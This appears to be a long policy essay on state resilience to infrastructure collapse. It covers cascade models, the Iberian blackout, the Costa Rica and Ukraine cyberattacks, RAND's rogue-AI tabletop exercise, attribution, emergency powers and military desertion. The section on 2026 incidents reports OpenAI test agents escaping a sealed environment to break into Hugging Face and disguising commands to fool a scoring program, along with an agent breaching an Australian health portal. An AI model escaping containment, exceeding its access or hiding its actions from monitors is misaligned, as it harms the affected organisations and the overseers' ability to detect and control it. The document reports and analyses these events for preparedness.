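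Suppose each node has four links on average. If 80 percent of the nodes survive the first damage, a single network keeps 76 percent of its original nodes working and the linked pair keeps 71 percent. If 62 percent survive, the single network still has 55 percent working, but the pair has only 37 percent. The pair collapses when the surviving fraction falls below 2.4554/k, where k is the average number of links per node, or about 0.61 in this case. About 31 percent of the pair's nodes still work at that threshold, and the slightest further damage reduces this to zero. A single network shrinks gradually and doesn't fail completely until the surviving fraction falls to 1/k, or 0.25.

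The collapse can also slow partway through. Working through the model's steps for p = 0.60, just below the threshold, shows the share of working nodes falling to 53 percent, then 43, 39 and 36. It then falls by only one or two points a round for several rounds, and an operator might think the worst was over. But the losses speed up again, and the last of the cluster disappears in the fifteenth round.

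Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few very well-connected hubs, which helps a single network withstand random damage, makes a linked pair of networks more fragile. This is because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

The main objection is that real systems are only partly coupled. Some power stations can run without the internet, and some computers have their own generators. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) added partial coupling to the model. Failures still passed back and forth, but when only a small share of nodes depended on the other network, the networks declined gradually instead of breaking down suddenly. In one version, every node in the second network depended on the first, and the decline was still gradual as long as no more than about 21 percent of the first network's nodes depended on the second.

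That result holds for networks whose links can join nodes at any distance. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports simulations of two networks laid out as flat grids, where each node connects only to its neighbours. Any dependence between the two networks made the collapse abrupt. Real power lines and cables mostly join nearby places, although long-distance lines make them less like a perfect grid. Partial coupling probably softens the collapse of real infrastructure, but this isn't certain enough to rely on.

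A more basic limit is that the model contains no repairs and treats every node outside the main cluster as dead. In practice, a town with its own generators can sometimes run by itself, and Petermann and colleagues recommend building isolated networks for this purpose. Batteries also give engineers time to make repairs. The model helps explain why a country might have less warning than its managers expect, but it can't be used to estimate how much damage a particular country could take.

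### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than twenty years. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel the following March. The panel found that several weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage had combined to cause the blackout.

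A grid has to keep its voltage within limits, and generators help by absorbing reactive power, which does no useful work but raises the voltage when there is too much of it. Earlier that day the grid had been oscillating, and the French and Spanish operators took agreed steps that calmed it but also raised the voltage. During the oscillations the operators had disconnected some of the devices that absorb reactive power because the voltage was too low. These had to be reconnected by hand, which took time, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the total capacity of such devices was in use.

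ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes what followed. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. They stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose, and protection systems disconnected other generators, some on settings that didn't meet the rules. Another 727 megawatts were lost at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

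Both countries had automatic defences designed to cut off customers when supply falls short. These activated but couldn't stop the blackout, because the voltage was too high. The cascade was as abrupt as the one in the Buldyrev model, but it ran through a single network and had little to do with broken links. A country can be exposed to more than one kind of sudden failure, and a defence against one may not work against another.

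During the 2025 Iberian blackout, trains stopped, card payments failed and millions of people couldn't get to work, Euronews reported. Portugal's transmission grid was running again at 00:22, according to Power Peak Digest. In Spain, the grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) had power in all its substations by 04:00 and was meeting 99.95 percent of demand by 07:00. A preprint, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, cites eight reported deaths and an outage of around ten hours.

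ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, said nothing in the findings on the Iberian blackout pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* (October 2025). A grid can fail without an attack, so an enemy might not need to do much to bring one down. The operators restarted the Iberian grid within a day, but nobody was working against them.

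### Costa Rica without its tax systems

Ransomware attacks on Costa Rica in 2022 disabled government computers but did not cut the electricity. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until the victim pays. On 18 April, two weeks after a presidential election, the criminal group Conti locked the finance ministry's systems. In May another group, Hive, hit the social security agency, which runs the public health service. The government counted 27 affected institutions. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office.

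The two main revenue streams affected by the cyberattacks, income taxes and customs duties, made up just over half of the government's income, according to *FAQ on the sovereign credit implications of recent cyberattacks* (2022), by the credit rating agency Moody's. Officials collected revenue by hand for about two months. Customs officers used paper forms and prioritised exports, so imported goods sat in the ports for 20 to 25 days. Doctors couldn't open patients' records, and hospitals at one point had to cancel or move 7 percent of appointments.

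Some public employees, including teachers, also went unpaid, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. Weber thought pay was a large part of what kept a state's staff obedient, so a state that can't run its payroll puts their loyalty at risk. In Costa Rica the disruption was short, so that loyalty was tested only briefly.

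The finance ministry had a copy of its data but no second system on which to use it. *Tras más de 72 horas, Hacienda desconoce impacto y alcance del hackeo* (2022) reports an interview, given within days of the hack, in which the ministry's head of information technology said the copy existed. A backup protects a government against losing its records permanently, but without a working system to use it on, officials may be unable to read those records for weeks.

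In the meantime, taxpayers paid through their local banks, and the government kept borrowing at home. Technicians cleaned more than 3,000 computers at the finance ministry, with help from the United States, Spain and Israel. A new tax portal opened on 13 June, and the customs system returned on 24 June, according to VATupdate's *Costa Rica reopens customs information system* (2022). Some tax procedures were still suspended in December, as EY's *La Administración Tributaria define cuáles gestiones y trámites han sido habilitadas* shows, and some patients' clinical data was never recovered, according to QCostarica's *Costa Rica did not pay hackers, rather millions to restore data*.

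Estimates of the economic cost differ widely. Moody's, writing while some systems were still down, expected it to be relatively small and kept its growth forecast at 4 percent. The World Bank's *Building cyber resilience at national scale* later put the losses at up to 2.4 percent of GDP. Even a loss that large would mean a bad year for a country that could still pay its debts.

### Ukraine's registers

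Taxes and wages depend on government registers of who people are, what they own and what they are owed. A pension office needs to know who is alive and entitled to a pension, a court needs to know who owns the house in dispute, and a tax office needs to know whom to bill. If those records are lost, officials may still be at their desks and police on the streets, but the state can no longer carry out many of its decisions. People outside the offices may not notice this loss of capacity for a while.

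On 19 December 2024 a cyberattack that Ukraine blames on Russia disabled registers belonging to the justice ministry, which manages about 60 state databases. The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack* reports that registrars recorded births, marriages and deaths on paper. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* explains that nobody could buy, sell or take a long lease on property without the real estate register, so most transactions had to wait.

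Paper worked for registering births but not for transferring houses, probably because people can record new facts on paper during an outage but can't easily use it to look up old ones. A registrar can write down a new birth without checking earlier records, but a notary can't safely transfer a house without checking who owns it and whether a bank has a claim on it.

Officials had promised to restore everything within two weeks. Three notarial registers came back on 30 December and the civil registry on 4 January, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Ministry of Justice restores all key services of main state register* (2025). The rest took until 20 January, 32 days after the attack. According to NV's *Ukrainian state registers resume operations after cyberattack by Russia* (2025), the last group included the property register and the systems for handling bankruptcies, enforcing court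 judgments and recording who was in custody.

The outage also reached offices that nobody had attacked. Babel's *All state registries have resumed operations after the Russian cyberattack* reports that technicians were still reconnecting the tax service, the interior ministry, the migration service and the pension fund, which all use the justice ministry's data. Such cascading failures within a government become more likely as departments stop keeping their own copies of data and rely on a shared one, though sharing saves money and prevents contradictions in ordinary times.

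Olha Stefanishyna, the justice minister, said that the attackers had tried and failed to undermine the functioning of the state. She also said that no data were lost, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*. Her ministry had an interest in saying so, but the registers were restored. If the data had been permanently lost, officials would have had to rebuild the registers from old papers and people's claims about what they owned. Many of those claims would have conflicted or been forged, like some of the identity cards in *Charlottesville*.

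Altered records might be even worse than missing ones. Officials know when a register is missing and can stop relying on it, but they would keep acting on a falsified one, paying the wrong people and evicting the wrong tenants. Once the tampering was discovered, people could dispute every entry. None of the three cases involved altered records, so there is little evidence of how a state would cope.

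### Why none of these states collapsed

None of the four states came near collapse, in large part because other systems were still working. Costa Rica had lost its tax computers, but it still had electricity, telephones and open banks, so people could pay their taxes at a counter. Ukraine's registrars still had offices to work in, and their system was soon repaired so that they could enter their paper records. Spain and Portugal lost electricity, on which nearly everything else depends, but only for hours. Many of the backups in the German study last longer than that, though not those for water or police radio.

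Outside help also mattered. The Iberian failure did not disturb the rest of the European grid. Costa Rica could call on foreign technicians, and since late March it had been able to draw on $284 million from the International Monetary Fund.

People also continued to accept their government. When Costa Rica refused to pay, Conti doubled its demand to $20 million and urged the public to overthrow the government. Moody's found that people rallied around the government instead. The president was in a strong position because he had a fresh majority and faced a foreign gang. An already unpopular government might have struggled more. SC Magazine's *Moody's says Costa Rican response shows 'resilience' of sovereign governments to ransomware* adds that national governments tend to have more money than local ones and stronger policy reasons to resist such groups. In Ukraine, the public had lived through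 nearly three years of full-scale invasion and already knew the enemy was real.

A conflict with machines might remove several of these advantages at once. An attacker that wanted neither money nor a single symbolic blow could disable power, telephones and registers together, so that each failure took away the usual substitute for another. For example, people cannot pay tax at a bank counter if the bank is closed, and staff cannot register births on paper if they cannot get to work. If many countries were under attack, foreign engineers would be busy at home. These are inferences from short events in which repair crews worked undisturbed, and no case shows what happens when the damage keeps coming back.

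The German timetable suggests that such an attacker would have to keep the power off for days to exhaust the cash and the food in the shops, and then keep interrupting fuel deliveries, all while thousands of people tried to work around the disruption. That is far harder than causing one blackout. It might also be against the attacker's interests, since AI systems need electricity and networks too.

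## How governments decide when they cannot identify the attacker

A government whose power grid or tax system fails has to respond before it knows the cause. Spain and Portugal had electricity again within a day of the 2025 blackout, but the expert panel investigating it didn't publish its final report until the following March. A wait like that does little harm after an accident but could be disastrous during an attack, because the right response to a foreign state may be wrong for a criminal gang or a machine.

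### What attribution involves

Attribution means finding out who or what carried out an attack. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the security scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe it as work on several levels. Technicians establish how the intruders got in, analysts work out what kind of operation it was, and political leaders decide whom to hold responsible. Knowing how the intruders got in may not settle whom to hold responsible.

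Attackers can also plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea. Within weeks, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that one of these traces was a forgery. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, make such clues less informative because they can copy tools they find online and so leave the same traces as other attackers. As an invented example, suppose investigators think China and a rogue AI (one acting outside anyone's control) are equally likely culprits, and then find code that Chinese hackers have used before. If that code would turn up in 80 percent of Chinese attacks and 10 percent of attacks by a rogue AI, the probability that China is responsible rises from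 50 to 89 percent. If the rogue AI would instead use the same code in 60 percent of its attacks, the probability rises only to 57 percent.

Identifying the software doesn't show who, if anyone, is directing it either. An agent might be working for a government, a thief or nobody. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that hackers were using an open-source AI tool to automate their intrusions. So an attack that looks as if a machine ran it may well have a person in charge.

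### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The closest thing to evidence on how officials would decide comes from crisis exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each run, eleven to fourteen people played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. The players needed no preparation and were to assume that, apart from the crisis, the world was much like the real one.

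| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government decision-makers | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

In the first turn, the players learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss likely culprits, military options against the suspected states, and whether to shut down digital systems to contain the damage.

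In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

Many players thought that the United States lacked the means to deal with even the first attack. If a rogue AI was behind it, they said, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. To prepare for such attacks, they wanted a way to analyse unfamiliar AI systems quickly, backups for finance, food and health care, and a response plan written before the crisis. The analysis would probably need help from AI companies, where most of the experts work. In the second turn, every group looked for ways to counterattack, but none was sure how to do it.

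### Why the responses excluded one another

The players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's cooperation at once to lock down networks before the AI agents spread further.

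Smith and colleagues report that the players saw these options as mutually exclusive. It would be very hard to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for deep cooperation. If the Chinese government saw American forces approaching, it would have every reason to suspect that a request for access to its networks was a trick. Cooperation would also be dangerous if China had launched the attack, because telling Beijing which American systems were infected would help it. Some of these steps are also hard to reverse. A president who mobilised in the first turn would have to ask for China's help after spending a week convincing it that war was coming.

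The players didn't feel able to wait for better evidence because they feared further attacks. They said that not knowing whether more would come would push them toward more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. Their lack of information also made it harder for them to choose the right action.

They did look for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Such steps mainly give governments more time. They can also do more harm than the label "no-regret" suggests, since isolating a data centre could cut a hospital off from its records.

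*Catastrophe through Chaos*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a similar danger on a larger scale. In its scenario, companies and governments make decisions under time pressure and uncertainty, each acting plausibly given its incentives and blaming the others, and the result is a disaster that nobody chose. The post is speculation, but one part of it is easier to believe after the exercise, which suggested that experienced people with good intentions could start a war by acting sensibly on a wrong guess.

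### Shutting down some machines and not others

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government's ability to do so was poor. Officials didn't know which systems were most at risk or which parts of the infrastructure to disconnect first. Private companies own most of the machines, and some of the makers are abroad. A shutdown switch might have to be a physical part of the machine, since compromised software could ignore a command. Two groups worried that security and civil rights could suffer if governments required such switches in many products.

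If governments can't shut down only the infected machines, they must either leave them running or turn off far more than necessary. Turning off that much would mean deliberately causing something like the German blackout scenario. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examined more extreme countermeasures and concluded that they were unreliable and could themselves do great damage to society.

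Neither of the two groups that discussed the public's role could agree on it. Some players thought the threat might justify a kind of civil defence in which people destroyed machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck the systems needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. Both groups did agree that the government would need to give people clear instructions.

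The opponents of civilian action seem to have the better case, at least in the first week. Civilians can't tell an infected delivery robot from a healthy one any better than the government can, and if the attacker turned out to be a foreign state, they would have destroyed their own equipment for nothing. The case for civilian action gets stronger if the government can no longer reach a town and a machine there is visibly hurting people.

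### How far to trust a tabletop exercise

An exercise like this can show which questions people ask and what they find missing, but not what they would do with lives at stake or whether their plans would work. RAND had also fixed the scenario in advance, so the players' decisions didn't change what the enemy did next.

The larger problem with the exercise is that RAND confirmed to the players, at the start of the second turn, that rogue agents were responsible. The players never had to act when they were only 60 percent sure who the attacker was, or after two intelligence agencies had disagreed for a month. If anything, the exercise makes the decision look easier than it would be.

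The four groups were also not independent samples of the American government. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts, and the third group included only one person with government experience. RAND chose many of the others for their interest in AI, gave every group much the same briefing and options, and decided beforehand to concentrate on loss of control. Agreement between the groups is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It is harder to dismiss the fact that players with years of experience in national security did not know how the government would disconnect a particular set of machines.

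A later set of exercises suggests that knowing the attacker wouldn't be enough. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded its developer. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer for information about its model's risks, which it had reasons to play down. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with similar abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download it, and the government lost the leverage it had over the first developer.

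### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, though no person had told them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, but they found a way out to the internet. According to AND Magazine, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't detect this until 19 July.

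OpenAI's technical report from August adds that Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. So for several days the victim and the public knew about the attack but not that a machine was responsible, and the company that ran the machines didn't know either. RAND's scenario, written a year earlier, allowed a week for attribution. In the real case, the company whose agents were responsible was willing to say so and had records of what they had done. Those records were not entirely reliable. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that agents had disguised their commands in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed. The agents were trying to fool an automated scoring program, not people, but hiding their actions for any reason makes investigation harder.

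In the second case, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June, and the government learned of it in September. The portal belongs to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A state can't respond to an intrusion, or warn its allies about it, until it knows the intrusion has happened.

Hugging Face and Medicare both continued to operate, and METR judged that the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to work out how their test was being scored. The two incidents are therefore weak evidence about what a hostile system could do to a state, but good evidence that detection and notification can be slow. A hostile system that tried to stay hidden could presumably avoid detection for longer.

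In November 2026, US officials had to argue that a week of outages was not an attack. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) lists the failures. On 12 November, a software bug disrupted Microsoft's email and messaging services for almost a day. On the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide, and airlines cancelled about 12,500. The payroll service Workday, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had outages over the next few days, followed on the 17th by Apple, the National Weather Service and the National Security Agency's internal classified network.

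Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98 percent certain that a cyberattack had not caused a spate of outages. He pointed out that nobody had claimed responsibility and that intelligence officials saw no suspicious traffic or "footprints" (Hindustan Times, *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages*, 2026). These are sensible tests for criminals and most states, but they are less useful against a rogue AI, which might have no reason to claim an attack and might alter the logs. In the same interview, Mullin passed on a theory from someone in the technology industry that AI had probably caused the outages by changing programs faster than older systems could cope with.

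Some outside experts weren't reassured. In *'It's not fine'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Herbert Lin of Stanford University said that a common agent behind all the failures seemed very unlikely, but that he couldn't rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence across so many systems "statistically improbable". Marlin's argument is weaker than it sounds, because large systems fail often, and people looking for a pattern count failures they would otherwise have ignored, such as an hour without the weather service's website. Several of the outages also had ordinary explanations, including a bug at Microsoft and an old router at the aviation agency.

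Marlin and Senator Mark Warner also suggested causes between accident and attack. The systems might share a supplier or a piece of software. Warner said AI is also finding security flaws so quickly that companies and agencies have to repair many systems at once, which puts them under strain. In that case, AI would have contributed to the outages without attacking anyone. A government that offers the public only "attack" or "coincidence" as explanations cannot explain this well, and people who stop believing its denials may be slow to believe a real warning.

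### Keeping lawful authority working

Plans for continuity of government set a legal order of succession. In the United States the vice-president comes first, then the speaker of the House of Representatives, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet. Governments also delegate authority beforehand, so that an official who can't reach a superior may still make certain decisions. They keep alternative sites far apart, and they use codes or other authentication so that the people receiving an order know it is genuine.

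Succession depends mostly on communications, because a successor has to learn that the leader is dead or out of reach, and everyone else has to learn who the successor is. On 11 September 2001 the president and vice-president were alive and in secure places, with working aircraft and bunkers, but the 9/11 Commission found that President Bush had trouble reaching senior officials and that his line to the vice-president kept cutting off. Leaders in Washington believed that fighter pilots over the city had orders to shoot down hostile aircraft, but the pilots never received those orders.

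Governments can reduce their dependence on communications by delegating decisions in advance. Each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Each submarine carries its letter in a safe, so the commander can get the orders without contacting London. The commander must still be sure that the government has been destroyed, and radio silence could have another cause.

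A machine conflict would make it particularly hard to verify who sent a message. A network that an enemy has entered might still seem to work, so officials would keep trusting it while it carried false orders in a minister's voice. If the network went dead instead, they would know to use their plans for lost communications. In the *Robot Insurgency* runs, only one of the four groups pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network. The others recommended large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society, apparently without asking how they would reach them.

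Codes printed on paper, couriers and a rule that a second person must confirm an order would all help, but they are slow. Delegating authority more widely would be faster, but dozens of regional officials and commanders would then have to decide for themselves who was attacking, and one of them might decide that it was China. Even when a genuine order is delivered correctly, people may refuse to carry it out.

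### The case for and against emergency powers

Emergency powers let a government act without the usual consent or delay. The main argument for them in a conflict with machines is speed, since software can spread across a country before a parliament can assemble. They can also give officials the legal authority to disconnect data centres and robots run by private companies, which might otherwise refuse. Without a suitable law, officials must either wait or break the rules and risk some of the government's legitimacy.

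Existing laws may not suit an attack whose source is unknown. A 1934 American statute allows the president to close or take control of communications facilities, in some cases only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how far it applies to the internet. It is also unclear whether a country can be at war with a program that belongs to nobody, so the president's legal powers in the first week might depend on who the attacker was, before anyone knew.

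The argument against emergency powers is also strongest when the attacker is unknown, because they give a government the most freedom when it knows the least. A mistaken shutdown could kill people, just as an attack could. The public would have no way to check the claim that a rogue AI was responsible. When Costa Rica declared an emergency in 2022, the criminals had identified themselves and were demanding money. A president who says that an invisible machine is attacking the country could use the claim against political opponents, and people who suspected this might resist measures that were necessary. If only a few people make the decisions, an enemy has fewer people to deceive. Emergency powers may also outlast the crisis, but the other objections apply even if every power expires on time.

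Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) propose a middle course in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House. Governments would establish crisis powers in advance, define the conditions for using them, and remain democratically accountable for what they did. This seems better than improvising, but much would depend on the conditions. A law that required proof of a rogue AI might never take effect, or might take effect after a false alarm. A law triggered by effects, such as the number of hospitals without power, could work whoever was responsible. Accountability would still require a parliament or a court that could meet and get reliable information, which is another reason to plan for lost communications.

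### The channel between the United States and China

All four groups of players in *Robot Insurgency* wanted a private line to China, set up before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials had hoped to discuss runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation treated the subject as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. The two governments did agree later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel returned in the spring of 2026, after the AI company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments.

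In September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

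An investor who spoke to AFP, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would sit at each end. A 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear explosion, is a useful precedent. But an AI agent in the wrong database is harder to recognise than a missing or exploding warhead. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. If the attack on Hugging Face had hit a Chinese company, the American government could not have sent a warning before 19 July unless it had found out before OpenAI did.

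The recipient also has to believe the message. A government whose AI had escaped would deny ordering the attack, but a government that had ordered it would probably say the same. To be convincing, a government telling the truth might have to hand over logs, let foreign specialists question its engineers or switch off some of its own systems. Each step would expose secrets that it wants to keep from its main rival. A hotline is very useful for delivering such evidence quickly, but the government still has to provide the evidence.

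Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules for AI and Xi called for coordination on safety. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

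### Plans for the first days

Much of the preparation that researchers recommend is meant to help governments learn sooner what is happening. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and AI developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They also recommend that governments protect employees who speak up and consider requiring companies to report incidents. A reporting rule with a short deadline might have shortened the delay in the Australian case, if OpenAI knew of the breach before it told the government. It wouldn't have helped in the Hugging Face case before 19 July, because the company that would have had to report the incident hadn't yet noticed it.

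Wilkinson and colleagues would give public AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, so that governments have their own experts to consult. They doubt that the United States and China will accept binding rules before a disaster, so they also suggest drafting treaties now that countries could adopt quickly after one. This would work only if governments could still negotiate by then.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, for example when many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise them, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system deliberately works against people. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Against an adversary, he recommends measures that officials authorise step by step, from closer monitoring and the isolation of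 particular systems to, in the worst case, shutting down power and factories. Officials would have to remove the threat before restoring services, because any remaining copies of the hostile system could resume the attack.

His scheme depends on knowing which kind of incident is under way, but his study leaves out detection and verification. He argues that the response should still work when both are poor. That is more plausible for the circuit-breakers, which react to what a system does, whatever its motives. But automatic protection can also do harm, as in the Iberian blackout, where devices that disconnected generators to protect them helped spread the failure.

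Gruetzemacher also proposes resilience, which would help whoever the attacker was. Spare power equipment and secure supplies of food and medicine would limit the harm from an attack or from a shutdown that the government itself ordered. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race to advanced AI. Gruetzemacher expects leaders who know their country can survive a shutdown to be more willing to order one in time. They might also be more likely to order one by mistake, though resilience would reduce the damage.

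## When officials and soldiers stop obeying

Even a government with working radios and a clear line of succession needs officials and soldiers to carry out its orders. Weber thought a ruler's staff stay loyal because they fear losing their pay and standing. That fear keeps them loyal only while they expect the government to survive, which depends on enough of them staying. Each soldier or official therefore stays partly because they expect the others to. If that expectation fails, a state can dissolve within days.

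### Why one soldier can change the result

The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a simple model of such situations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group that the person would have to see join first. People with a threshold of zero, whom he called instigators, riot even if nobody else does. People with more to lose from an arrest have higher thresholds.

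The same reasoning applies to desertion. In a unit of 100 soldiers, one might have a threshold of 0 desertions, another a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first soldier leaves whatever the others do. That prompts the soldier with a threshold of 1 to leave, then the soldier with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have left. If the soldier with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first soldier would still leave, but nobody would follow after only one desertion, so 99 soldiers would stay.

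The two units have average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. Someone who saw only the results would call one unit disloyal and the other loyal, although they are almost the same. A morale survey would probably miss the difference, because one person accounts for it.

Real thresholds aren't so evenly spaced, but the result doesn't depend on even spacing. Suppose they follow a bell curve with an average of 25 desertions. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread, is 12, about four soldiers leave, but if it is 13, nearly everyone does. In the second case the unit empties slowly at first, with fewer than ten soldiers gone after six rounds but about 94 after eleven.

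The economist Thomas Schelling worked on similar models at about the same time. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he suggested applying them to bank runs, revolutions and jaywalking, and his main finding was that the same group may have several stable outcomes. An army could be stable both at nearly full strength and at nearly zero, and a shock could move it from one to the other.

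Another economist, Timur Kuran, explained why such collapses surprise almost everyone. In his work on the revolutions of 1989, he argued that people who dislike a government often pretend to support it because honesty is dangerous, which he called preference falsification. Since people see only one another's pretence, both they and the government overestimate how much support it has. In East Germany, demonstrators in Leipzig went largely unpunished in October 1989, others learned that they weren't alone, and the crowds grew within weeks from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Kuran cited a survey, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which only 5 percent of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected such a revolution.

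Pretence of this kind is probably common in armies, where a soldier who admits to thinking about desertion risks prison. Kuran also pointed out that once a regime has fallen, people have the opposite incentive and claim they never believed in it. This makes interviews after a collapse hard to interpret.

Cascade models became a popular explanation of the Arab Spring, and *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) discusses problems with applying them to uprisings. In armies, nobody can measure soldiers' thresholds for deserting in advance, so the model can fit almost any outcome afterwards. The simple version also leaves out officers, who can punish deserters, reward those who stay or send in a more reliable unit. Desertions that happen together don't prove a cascade either, because a hundred soldiers who hear on the same morning that their pay has stopped might all leave regardless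 of what the others do.

### Afghanistan in August 2021

The Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on its books when the United States withdrew. The Taliban took 33 of the country's 34 provinces in ten days, starting on 6 August 2021. President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August. By then six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the American inspector general who oversaw spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction.

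The loss of American air support and foreign aircraft mechanics explains much of the Afghan army's collapse in 2021. The United States had built an army that relied on American air power, and in February 2020 it signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw. American airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the agreement. As the Taliban cut the roads, the small Afghan air force had to fly food and ammunition to scattered bases. Foreign contractors did most of the repairs on its aircraft, and they left by the summer of 2021. A former Afghan general told SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction, that 60 percent of the Black Hawk helicopters were out of service within months.

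Some supplies existed but didn't reach the soldiers. Contractors had run the computerised inventory, and after they left, officials had almost no way to look up what was in the depots. Ghani had moved large contracts into a central office to fight corruption, which delayed deliveries of food and fuel. Many soldiers and police hadn't been paid for months. In one district of Ghazni province, troops under siege for a week were drinking rainwater, and they held out for an hour and a half when the attack came.

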